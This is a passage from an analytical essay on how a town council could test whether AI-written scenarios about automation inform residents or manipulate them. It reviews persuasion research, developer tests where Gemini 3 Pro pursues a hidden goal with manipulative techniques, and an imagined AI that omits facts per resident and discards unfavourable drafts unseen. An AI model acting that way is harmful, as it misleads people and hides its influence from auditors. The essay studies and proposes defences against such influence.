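A prediction that people would reject a change deserves more weight than a prediction that they would approve of it. Yudkowsky writes of his design that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now", and a council that expected residents to regret closing the nursing school would have good reason to delay. If the prediction turned out to be wrong, the council could close the school the following year. But a prediction that residents would approve of automation could lead the council to do things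 that it couldn't easily undo.

The AI could still tell the resident what it expects her to conclude, as long as it also tells her why. Simply predicting that she will come to support automation gives her nothing to examine. If the AI says that she will probably change her mind when she learns that the bakery would stay open three mornings a week, she can check whether that is true and consider whether three mornings would be enough.

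## How to detect manipulation through scenario framing

The resident can check the reasons the AI gives her, but checking what it leaves out is much harder. The same is true of the hall, the survey question and anything else the council shows her. Before the council treats her answer as a considered view, it should find out whether the scenario informed or steered her.

Suppose the council commissions three short scenarios about life in the automated town. The first is a retired baker's account of her first spring without a 4 a.m. alarm. Every detail is accurate, and some readers cry. The second is a two-page table of costs and benefits in dry official language, but its author has left out the closure of the nursing school. In the third, a campaigner says she wants people to vote for automation and then argues for it.

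### Three definitions of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally influencing someone's decision in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. If whoever made the table left out the nursing school on purpose, the table fits this definition best, because nothing on the page suggests that a line is missing. The campaigner hides nothing, so the definition doesn't apply there. Readers of the baker's story know that it moves them, but they may not know that the council interviewed forty bakers and picked the happiest.

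*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the objection that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these tactics are hard to miss. If the campaigner added that neighbours would stop speaking to anyone who voted no, she would be manipulating residents openly.

Another definition is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The encyclopedia points out that this is a very demanding standard. It lists ten everyday tactics, from charming someone to making her doubt her own judgement, and none of them completely bypasses the target's ability to deliberate. The council's three scenarios don't either. Someone who studies the table may reason well from the facts in front of her and still reach a conclusion she would have rejected if she had known about the nursing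 school.

Manipulation may instead mean exploiting a weakness. Susser and colleagues include this in their definition. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, say that a manipulator deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The table's author exploits the fact that people rarely notice what is missing. The baker's story is harder to classify. If the council sends it only to residents it knows are exhausted, the council is taking advantage of them. But other residents may learn something from the story that a table can't convey, such as what a free morning feels like.

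These definitions all allow intention to matter, but an outsider can seldom observe it. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that, roughly, a manipulator tries to give people attitudes that he himself thinks are faulty. On this view, an author who sincerely considered the nursing school irrelevant would not have manipulated anyone, but his readers would be just as badly informed. The council needs to know his intention to decide whether to dismiss him, but the effect on residents matters more when it decides whether to rely on their answers.

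The author might reply that every scenario has to leave something out and put something first. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. One passenger, Jones, uses this as cover to knock a rival for a job out of the car just as the door closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse his. Likewise, having to put the facts in some order doesn't excuse the author for choosing one he expects to mislead people.

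The most useful test for the council is probably whether a scenario would have had the same effect if residents had known how its author made it and what he left out. The campaigner's letter passes easily, but the table fails. The baker's story passes if readers would react in much the same way after learning how the council chose her. This test won't detect open threats and guilt trips, so the council has to look for those separately.

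### Why a changed answer is not enough

Suppose the resident reads one of the scenarios and changes her answer from no to yes. She may have learned how large her share would be, or formed a preference for the first time, or answered differently for no particular reason. The first survey may also have affected her second answer. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

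Good arguments can change people's minds, just as manipulation can. If the council treated every changed answer as a sign of manipulation, it would have to discard the answers of people who changed their minds because they had learned something. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out manipulation either, because a frightening scenario may stop someone who was about to reconsider a "no" from doing so.

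Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Guilt-tripping someone is an attack on her judgement even if she shrugs it off. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, and prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. By that standard, the council might do nothing wrong if it steered residents into lives they then enjoyed. But it would still have failed to find out what they thought, because their answers would partly reflect its own opinion.

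*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. The council therefore has to compare what happens to the people who read the scenarios, as well as examine the scenarios for manipulative passages.

### How much a conversation with AI can change

The largest such comparison is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. For most of them, the model tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the final ratings of the people the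 models tried to persuade and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The models persuaded best by supplying information. They moved people by 8.3 points when the researchers told them only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that sound more manipulative, or at least more psychological, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values.

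The information was often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Models may make more mistakes when they produce more claims quickly. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

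Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for doing well. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

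The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Whether people thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So the council can't find out whether a scenario informed residents by asking them if they feel informed.

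The AI also changed how much people donated. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either conversation.

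This evidence concerns British policies and a familiar charity, so the figures don't apply directly to a town without paid work. The effects could be larger there, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat greater among people who knew less about the issue, and nobody in the town knows much about living there after automation. The effects could also be smaller, because people may be more attached to their jobs than to their views on a policy they rarely think about.

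### What developers test for

AI companies have begun to test their own models for manipulation. In the most detailed of these tests, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of participants read cards that argued for one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour the riskier of two funds. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

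A second language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred independently, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

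1 − (1 − 0.303)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.84

in the first version and

1 − (1 − 0.088)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.37

in the second. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but many more people must have met one in the first version. Yet on public policy the two versions were about equally effective at changing beliefs and getting people to sign petitions. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on one measure of belief change each.

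Some cues may backfire. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

The council's own table shows another reason it can't rely on counting cues. Leaving out the nursing school involves no fear, guilt or urgency, so a judge looking for these eight cues would find nothing wrong with it.

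Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier test on 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with a model that was instructed to persuade and could use manipulative techniques, and the other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near its alert threshold for this risk.

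That threshold is for severe, large-scale harm, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists under misuse. A model could stay well below it and still change the result of a close vote in one town. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to biased written material, not how far it moves people who have read nothing.

Other tests measure different things. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the only manipulation test is a game in which one model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword without saying it first. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the time, and xAI inferred that the model's persuasive abilities don't pose significant risks. That inference is weak because no people took part. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the models tested, which included Grok 4.20, were taken together more persuasive to people than the experts were.

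*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* examines whether models will attempt harmful persuasion, such as talking someone into a crime, and reports that many leading models readily did so when asked. A model's refusal to promote crime is weak evidence of how fairly it would describe a town without paid work, because that is a respectable request.

### Tests the council could run

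The council can learn more by comparing residents' answers to different scenarios, ideally ones written by rival authors. It gives the same fact sheet to someone who favours automation and someone who opposes it, and each writes a scenario. It then randomly assigns each resident one of the two to read. If the two groups give very different answers, those answers depend heavily on the author's emphasis, tone and choice of detail. Each side should choose its own author, because a council that wanted a particular result could hire a weak writer for the other side. The comparison can't reveal an error in the fact sheet or a drawback that neither author mentions.

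The council also needs a control group that answers twice without reading anything in between. Changes in its answers show how much opinion shifts because of the news, the season or the repetition itself. In the Japanese rice experiment, opinion shifted somewhat even among people who only discussed the options, and without a control group the council might attribute a change like that to the scenario. Comparing the groups can show how much change the scenario caused, but not whether it educated people or manipulated them.

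The council can easily vary order and vividness. Half the residents could read about the lost jobs before the free mornings, and the other half the reverse. Some could get the baker's experiences as a story and others as a list. If support depends heavily on which part came last, the council shouldn't treat either figure as settled. Staff need to give everyone the same spoken instructions, since people may infer what the organisers expect from even a short prompt like the one in the virtual footbridge study. These comparisons won't establish which version is better, because a difference between the story and the list may mean that the story exaggerates or that the list is too dry to take in.

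Another check, the reversal test, looks for bias towards the way things are now. It is for cases where people think that changing something in one direction would be bad. Bostrom and Ord (2006) introduce it in *The Reversal Test* and apply it to raising human intelligence. They ask people who object to this whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most would say no, which implies that the present level is about right. People who hold that view should then explain why it is. The test works for any proposed change along a continuous scale, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *The reversal test*.

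Some evidence supports their suspicion. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service chose what they already had, and so did 58% of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it would be quite a coincidence if so many already had the service that suited them best.

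In the town, the council could ask the resident whether she opposes cutting paid work by five hours a week, and whether she would welcome adding five. If she rejects both, she should be able to say why the present number is right. She may have a good reason, such as that people have arranged childcare, rent and friendships around it. Or she may say that five hours fewer would be fine but no paid work at all would be terrible. In that case the test has found no bias, since she isn't defending the present. The test works best for small changes, so it is less suited to automation, which is a large one.

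The council can apply the same idea to a scenario by reversing its starting point, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. Some residents would read about a town that has been automated for years and is considering bringing back paid work. If they prefer automation, while residents who read the ordinary version prefer work, both groups may be favouring whatever is already in place. Reversing the scenario would not reveal what it omits, because if the original left out the nursing school, the reversed version would too.

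A before-and-after quiz on facts such as the size of the monthly share is more direct, especially if the council compares each resident's answers with whether she changed her mind. If residents changed their minds and still think the share is twice its real size, the scenario has misled them or at least failed to correct them. The results depend on which questions are asked, so both rival authors should contribute some. The quiz can't detect influence that doesn't depend on factual errors, since a resident who was swayed by the scenario's music could still answer every question correctly.

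The council could also tell a random half of the residents who wrote the scenario and what that person wanted them to conclude. If the scenario has no effect on those residents, its effect on the others probably depended on their not knowing this. But people may discount a sound argument because its author has a stake in it. The disclosure may also make no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Even readers who know the author's aim won't learn from it what the author left out.

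Finally, the council can ask again after a delay, when the hall's appeal has faded. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. A change of mind that disappears overnight was not really a considered view. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and a false belief about the monthly share could last for years if nobody corrects it.

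### A worked example

Suppose the council combines several of these tests. It randomly assigns 1,200 residents to three groups of 400. The control group answers twice and reads nothing. The second group reads the favourable author's scenario, and the third reads the sceptical author's. Both reading groups later receive the other author's scenario and answer again two weeks after that.

| Share who support automation | Favourable version first | Sceptical version first | Control |
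|---|---|---|---|
| After one version, or when re-asked | 62% | 35% | 42% |
| Two weeks after reading both | 47% | 44% | Not asked again |

Support for automation differs between the two groups by 62 − 35 = 27 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. A council that had commissioned only one scenario would have announced a clear majority for automation if the scenario was favourable, or against it if the scenario was sceptical.

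Compared with the control group, the favourable version raised support by 20 points and the sceptical one lowered it by 7. The average shift is

(20 − 7) / 2 = 6.5 points.

It is tempting to treat the 6.5 points as the effect of the facts and the rest as slant. To see what that assumes, let s be the shift that a perfectly fair account of the fact sheet would cause, and let b<sub>F</sub> and b<sub>S</sub> be the slant that the favourable and sceptical authors add. Then

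s + b<sub>F</sub> = 20 and s + b<sub>S</sub> = −7.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b<sub>F</sub> − b<sub>S</sub> = 27, whatever s is, so authorship matters a great deal. But with two equations and three unknowns, the council can't work out s or how slanted each author was. If the authors were equally slanted in opposite directions, s is 6.5. If the sceptic had no slant, s is −7 and the favourable author added 27 points. If the favourable author had no slant, s is 20 and the sceptic took away 27 points.

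Once people have read both versions and two weeks have passed, the gap is down to 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Which version people read first no longer seems to make much difference, though the true gap could still be as large as 10 points. Across the two groups, an average of 45.5% are in favour, with a margin of about 3.5 points. The council can reasonably say support falls short of a majority among residents who have heard both sides. It can't say the exercise changed opinion overall, because 45.5% is too close to the control group's 42%.

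Residents' views may have converged because they weighed both versions and reached similar conclusions, or because they forgot most of what they read and drifted back towards their original views. The final figures are close to the control group's, so forgetting is a serious possibility. The council could investigate by repeating the quiz after two weeks. It could also add a group that reads only one version and then waits. If that group drifts back just as far, the second version probably didn't cause the convergence. The control group should answer again at the same time, in case opinion has changed across the whole town.

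Even if residents remember everything, the two groups could converge because both are missing the same fact. Suppose the fact sheet doesn't mention the nursing school, so neither author does, and that learning about its closure would reduce support by 15 points in both groups. Support would then be 32% and 29% instead of 47% and 44%, but the gap would still be 3 points. The council can't detect such an omission by comparing the groups, because an equal effect on both doesn't change the difference between them.

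The council has to look beyond the two authors to find such omissions. It could publish the fact sheet and invite anyone who stands to lose, such as nurses and bakers, to say what is missing. It could also ask residents what they wanted to know and couldn't find out. If someone mentions the nursing school, another group can read versions that include it. Even then, people will quite likely fail to imagine some drawbacks of a future so unlike the present.

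### When no two residents read the same text

So far, everyone in a group has read the same scenario. An AI could instead write a separate one for each resident that includes her street, her trade and her worries. This might help her understand what automation would mean for her, but it would also give the AI a chance to find her weak points. Susser and colleagues worry about this, and describe digital platforms as settings that adapt to each person in real time and keep learning about her. They cite a newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure, although the company said it had never used this to target advertisements.

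The evidence on how much personalisation adds to persuasion is mixed. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, using people's initial opinions, their reasons and, in some cases, details such as age and party. On average these added only 0.43 points. But *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that tying an AI's arguments to people's own circumstances made them much more likely to reconsider. The studies measured different outcomes. They also used different information about people, and the town's AI, after years of conversation, would know much more about someone's life than her age and party.

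Even if personalisation hardly increases persuasion, it makes selective omission harder to find. Suppose the AI mentions the nursing school's closure to 85% of residents who already support automation but to only 20% of those who oppose it. Each scenario is accurate and, like any short text, leaves something out, so a resident who reads only her own sees nothing odd. To find the pattern, somebody has to compare hundreds of scenarios with a list of the relevant facts.

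The council can still use rival authors, but it has to vary the AI's instructions instead of the text. One version of the AI would be told to write favourable personalised scenarios and the other sceptical ones, and each resident would be randomly assigned to a version. To measure what personalisation adds, the council could give some residents a scenario written for a randomly chosen neighbour, with the names removed. If scenarios written for the residents themselves change their views much more than those written for neighbours, personalisation is adding to the effect. The council would then have to read a sample to judge whether the AI had chosen details because they were relevant to the resident or because they were likely to persuade her.

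An auditor can't reconstruct any of this from the final answers. At a minimum, the council would have to keep:

- the full text that each resident saw, in order and with times;
- the AI's instructions, the model version and everything it knew about her;
- the drafts that the system rejected, and its rule for choosing among them;
- the list of facts available to the AI, with a record of which ones it told her;
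- the result of the lottery, her answers before and after, and whether she dropped out.

Rejected drafts are easy to overlook. In some of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9. Nobody reading the conversation could have seen the selection. If the town's AI worked this way, each reply might look fair even while the system regularly discarded drafts that mentioned the nursing school. An auditor with both the sent replies and the rejected drafts could count how often that happened.

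No auditor could read everything, so other AI models would do some of the work. Auditors can check such a model against human judgement before relying on it. Akbulut and colleagues compared theirs with 5,401 human annotations and with expert judgements. Hackenburg and colleagues' automated accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But a fact-checking model examines only the claims a scenario makes, so to find omissions, the auditor has to give it the list of facts. People who disagree about automation should draw up that list together. The auditor should also avoid using the model that wrote the scenarios, because it might miss the same facts it left out.

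These records would contain details of residents' debts, health and loneliness, which anyone who obtained them could use to influence each person. The council should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them. It could also let each resident see her own file, including the facts the AI knew and didn't mention to her. She may be the first to notice an omission, such as the AI's failure to tell her about the nursing school.

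## Rules that combine present preferences and considered views

Even after testing its scenarios, the council has to tell the AI what to do when people's first answers differ from their considered views. Suppose the town has 1,000 voters. On the phone, 420 support automation and 580 oppose it. If everyone went through a fair programme of descriptions, objections and time at home, 200 opponents would come round and 70 supporters would turn against it, so 550 would be in favour. The council could give the AI any of these rules:

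- Present preferences decide, unless a person asks for help reflecting.
- Considered views guide what the AI proposes, but people can block a proposal by refusing it now.
- Considered views count for more the harder an action is to reverse.
- Irreversible choices wait until people have formed their views and the council has tested them.

### Help for those who ask

If an AI follows people's present preferences unless they ask for help, nobody has to reflect against their will. This rule works well for choices that affect only the resident, such as how many shifts to take.

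In a town vote, though, the result may depend on who asks for help. Suppose 120 of the 200 persuadable opponents ask, along with 10 of the 70 persuadable supporters. Automation then gets 420 + 120 − 10 = 530 votes and passes. If 60 opponents and 40 supporters ask instead, it gets 440 and fails, although the voters and the arguments are the same. The people with the most to learn may be the least likely to ask. A resident who wrongly believes that her share would barely cover the rent has no reason to think she needs help.

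*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that offers such help and turns the conversation into a personal reward model, which predicts how one particular person would judge an AI's behaviour. In its first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether a blue agent gathering apples on a small grid was respectful towards agents with orchards of their own. Each person commented on a few varied episodes. A language model guessed which features she was relying on, suggested others, and asked her why they did or didn't matter. It then looked for the episode it was least sure about, using

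U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|,

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". An episode at 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so it is worth asking about, while one at 0.95 and 0.05 scores only 0.1.

Participants spent about 16 minutes on this and then labelled 50 episodes. The personal models predicted their labels with 68% accuracy, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the personal models scored 65%, compared with 53% without the dialogue. Small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's own labels scored 59% in the first study, below the personal models, but 79% in the second, well above them. The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, so it is most useful when examples are scarce and people differ a lot.

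The participants gave their labels after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. Part of the gain may come from showing the model the conversation that had just shaped their answers. Nobody checked whether people still held their new definitions a week later. Participants could also see the whole grid, whereas the resident can see very little of a town without paid work. Because the model was wrong about apples roughly a third of the time, it shouldn't vote for her on automation, though its questions might help her prepare.

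### Proposals that people can refuse

The council could instead send a random sample of residents through the programme and use their considered views to shape a proposal, such as automating but keeping the training courses open. The whole town, which would have to live with the result, could then accept or reject it.

The council has to decide how many refusals block a proposal, and if it decides after seeing the survey, it is choosing the result. If one refusal is enough, the town will probably never change anything. If a majority is needed, the 580 opponents block automation. If two thirds of voters, or 667, are needed, the town automates even though 58% of them object.

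Refusals also have to be repeated, while a single acceptance can close the ovens for good. If each new proposal has a 10% chance of getting through a tired electorate, and the votes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65.

As with the AI's requests for permission, the council would need to limit how often the same plan can come back. Even a successful refusal may not preserve what people wanted to keep. If the next town automates and sells cheap bread, the bakery may close anyway, and residents will have lost their jobs without getting a monthly share.

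Some people will refuse because of a factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran propose a condition they call epistemic integrity: an AI must not act in ways expected to increase people's factual errors about things that shape their preferences, and it may help reduce those errors. The condition doesn't apply to moral disagreements, so the AI could correct the resident's figure for her share but not her belief that people should earn their living.

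### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Askell and Carlsmith published with colleagues on 21 January 2026, comes fairly close to this mixture of proposing and deferring. Claude is to consider a user's "immediate desires", the "final goals" behind them, and her long-term wellbeing. A user who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content rewritten. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to do it her way. Unlike under the council's rule, the advice comes from Claude's judgement rather than the user's considered view.

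In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith treat reliance on AI as acceptable when it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve needs a different kind of help. Claude usually has to predict what a person would endorse. To guard against overconfident predictions, the constitution tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

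The constitution protects a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". That right covers the resident's working hours but not the future of everyone's jobs, so it can't settle the town's vote.

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes the first as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

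These values favour helping the resident think rather than asking her once and acting on the answer. But "what matters to them" could refer to her no on the phone, her yes in the hall or her doubt a week later. New guidance in the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what people want. That could help a model tell a lasting commitment from a passing mood. But if an AI has talked to her for years, it may have helped form the preferences it infers.

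OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can learn little from them about difficult cases.

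Both companies leave much to the model's judgement. But Askell and Carlsmith also say that clear rules make the most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Automating a town plausibly meets all three conditions, so the council has good reason to want an explicit rule even if an AI model handles everyday requests well without one.

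### Weighing answers by reversibility

The council could let present preferences govern actions that are easy to undo and give considered views more weight as actions become more permanent. Let r run from 0 for an action nobody can undo to 1 for one that people can undo completely. If P is the average present rating of an action and C the average considered rating, its score is

V = rP + (1 − r)C.

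Suppose residents rate automation at −4 now and would rate it at +2 after reflection, and both ratings are the same for a trial as for a permanent change. The score is then −4r + 2(1 − r), or 2 − 6r. A three-month trial with r = 0.9 scores −3.4, so the AI rejects it. Permanently closing the bakery and the nursing school, with r = 0.1, scores 1.4, so the AI goes ahead.

When the considered view is favourable, giving it more weight makes the AI more likely to take irreversible actions, which is the opposite of what the rule should do. The rule seems cautious because it demands more thought before such actions. The council can fix this by adding requirements instead of shifting weight. A permanent change would need both ratings to be positive, while a trial would need only one and would involve only volunteers. These requirements would allow the trial but not the closures.

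Somebody still has to set r, and it varies from person to person. A 30-year-old baker could retrain if the town changed its mind after five years, but a 60-year-old probably couldn't. The council also has to assess a series of steps together, because if it has an independent 95% chance of being able to undo each of ten steps, its chance of being able to undo all ten is only about 60%.

An AI's influence may be harder to undo than its individual actions. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that persist, personalise or exert a large influence should meet stronger requirements than ones whose effects are small and brief. The resident can end a chat about the pleasures of leisure by closing the app, but the effects of ten years of daily chats may not be reversible.

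### Waiting until views are ready

Delaying irreversible choices fits another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions, empowerment under uncertainty. This condition requires that the less confident an AI is about what people want, the more it favours actions that preserve their ability to shape their own future.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Suppose automation is worth 10 if it suits the town and −30 if it doesn't, while keeping paid work is worth 0. The council thinks it suits the town with probability p. Automating now is worth

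10p − 30(1 − p).

If waiting would reveal the truth for certain at a total cost of c, and the town then automated only if automation suited it, waiting would be worth

10p − c.

Waiting is better than automating now if the loss from delay, c, is less than 30(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the council should accept a delay if the loss is less than 3. At p = 0.7, waiting is better than automating now if the loss is less than 9, but if it is more than 7, the town would do better to give up on the idea and keep paid work. Real tests reveal less than this example assumes, so the council should usually accept only smaller losses to run them.

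Waiting can be irreversible too. If the hospital can't find enough nurses and machines could do some of their work, patients may die while the council refines its questionnaires. But once the nursing school closes, the town may not be able to replace the teachers. If the council can't make any irreversible choice until people's views are ready, it can neither close the school nor leave the patients waiting. It could let machines cover the night wards and pay to keep the school open, even if some graduates aren't needed. It should also set an end date for the tests, because people who prefer things as they are can always ask for another.

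More time won't necessarily produce agreement. An audit might settle a disagreement between the 550 and the 450 about whether the payments are secure. But if they disagree about whether free time is worth more than being needed, they may still disagree in two years, even after everyone has carefully formed and tested their views. The council then needs a voting rule. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect the 450 from a permanent change they reject, but it would also let them keep the 550 in jobs the 550 would rather give up.

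### Ratings after two days

Experience tests a view in ways reflection can't, and researchers have begun asking people what they think of AI answers some time after receiving them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When participants later opened an email that was on the same topic as a conversation and shared enough words with it, the extension showed them the conversation and asked them to rate it again.

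The extension captured 182 conversations, and 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71, falling in 32 and rising in 8. The average fall was 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed more often, in 54 cases, but in both directions, and the average change wasn't statistically significant.

The fall in trust is suggestive but weak evidence. The researchers compared five qualities, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The 71 pairs also came from only eight people. No group rated answers again without a related email, so some of the changes may be due to people rating inconsistently. Gebreegziabher and colleagues point out that the email doesn't prove anyone had acted on the answer. A person planning a holiday could open a hotel advertisement and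 get the same prompt as someone who had booked a room.

The interviews are more informative about why people change their minds. One participant emailed colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described to her, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, but found parts of it confusing and got a smaller meal than expected. The first could have checked the policy before sending the email, but the second had to cook the meal to find out how much it made. Similarly, the council can check the legal guarantee behind the monthly share before it automates, but nobody can check in advance what the fifteenth year will feel like.

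Most of the captured conversations (69%) were about homework. The researchers say that two weeks is too short to follow career choices, financial commitments and slower changes in what people prefer. The council could use their method in its trials by asking volunteers about automated bread after they have eaten it for a month. But it can't use the method to learn what people would later prefer for the whole town until the town has already changed.

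### Endorsement at which date?

Kanwal and Tran's reflective-endorsement constraint covers longer periods in principle. It requires a person's dissatisfaction to stay within a set tolerance when she looks back from a final time T. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this makes endorsement "horizon-relative", so the result can depend on the choice of T.

Suppose the resident would be miserable in her first year without work but later come to like it. On a scale from 0 to 10, her dissatisfaction is 7 after one year, 4 after five and 1 after fifteen. With a tolerance of 3, automation fails if the council asks after one or five years and passes if it asks after fifteen. A neighbour who at first enjoys the time off but later feels useless might score 1, 4 and 7, so for him automation passes after one year and fails after five or fifteen. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require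 endorsement over a period of time. Averaging the three scores gives 4 for each person, so automation fails for both, but somebody has to choose the dates and how much weight each gets.

They define dissatisfaction as high when the person would prefer a "readily available revision" of what happened, but don't say which parts of the story count as revisable. If the council counts only changes the town can still make, the resident's regret about the bakery is ignored once the ovens are gone, and the most irreversible decisions become the easiest to pass. The council should instead count the alternatives that were available when it decided.

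It would also have to decide which kind of preference matters at time T. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. After fifteen years, the resident might enjoy nearly every day and still wish she were a baker.

Kanwal and Tran combine endorsement with their limit on influence, which matters because the AI will have helped to shape a person's later verdict. Even so, the endorsement constraint seems more useful to the council for rejecting plans that people would probably regret at every date than for proving that a plan is good.

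### Norms instead of preferences

All four rules assume that the AI should aim at some version of what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms.

In the town, the AI's role is something like that of a good council clerk, who gives everyone the same figures, reports objections fairly and doesn't campaign. The AI could do this without knowing whether the resident's no or her yes is the better guide. Supporters and opponents of automation could also agree on these duties more easily than on automation itself, since both want an accurate figure for the monthly share. Claude's constitution already includes norms of this kind. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude shouldn't tell even white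 lies, although many users would probably enjoy hearing some.

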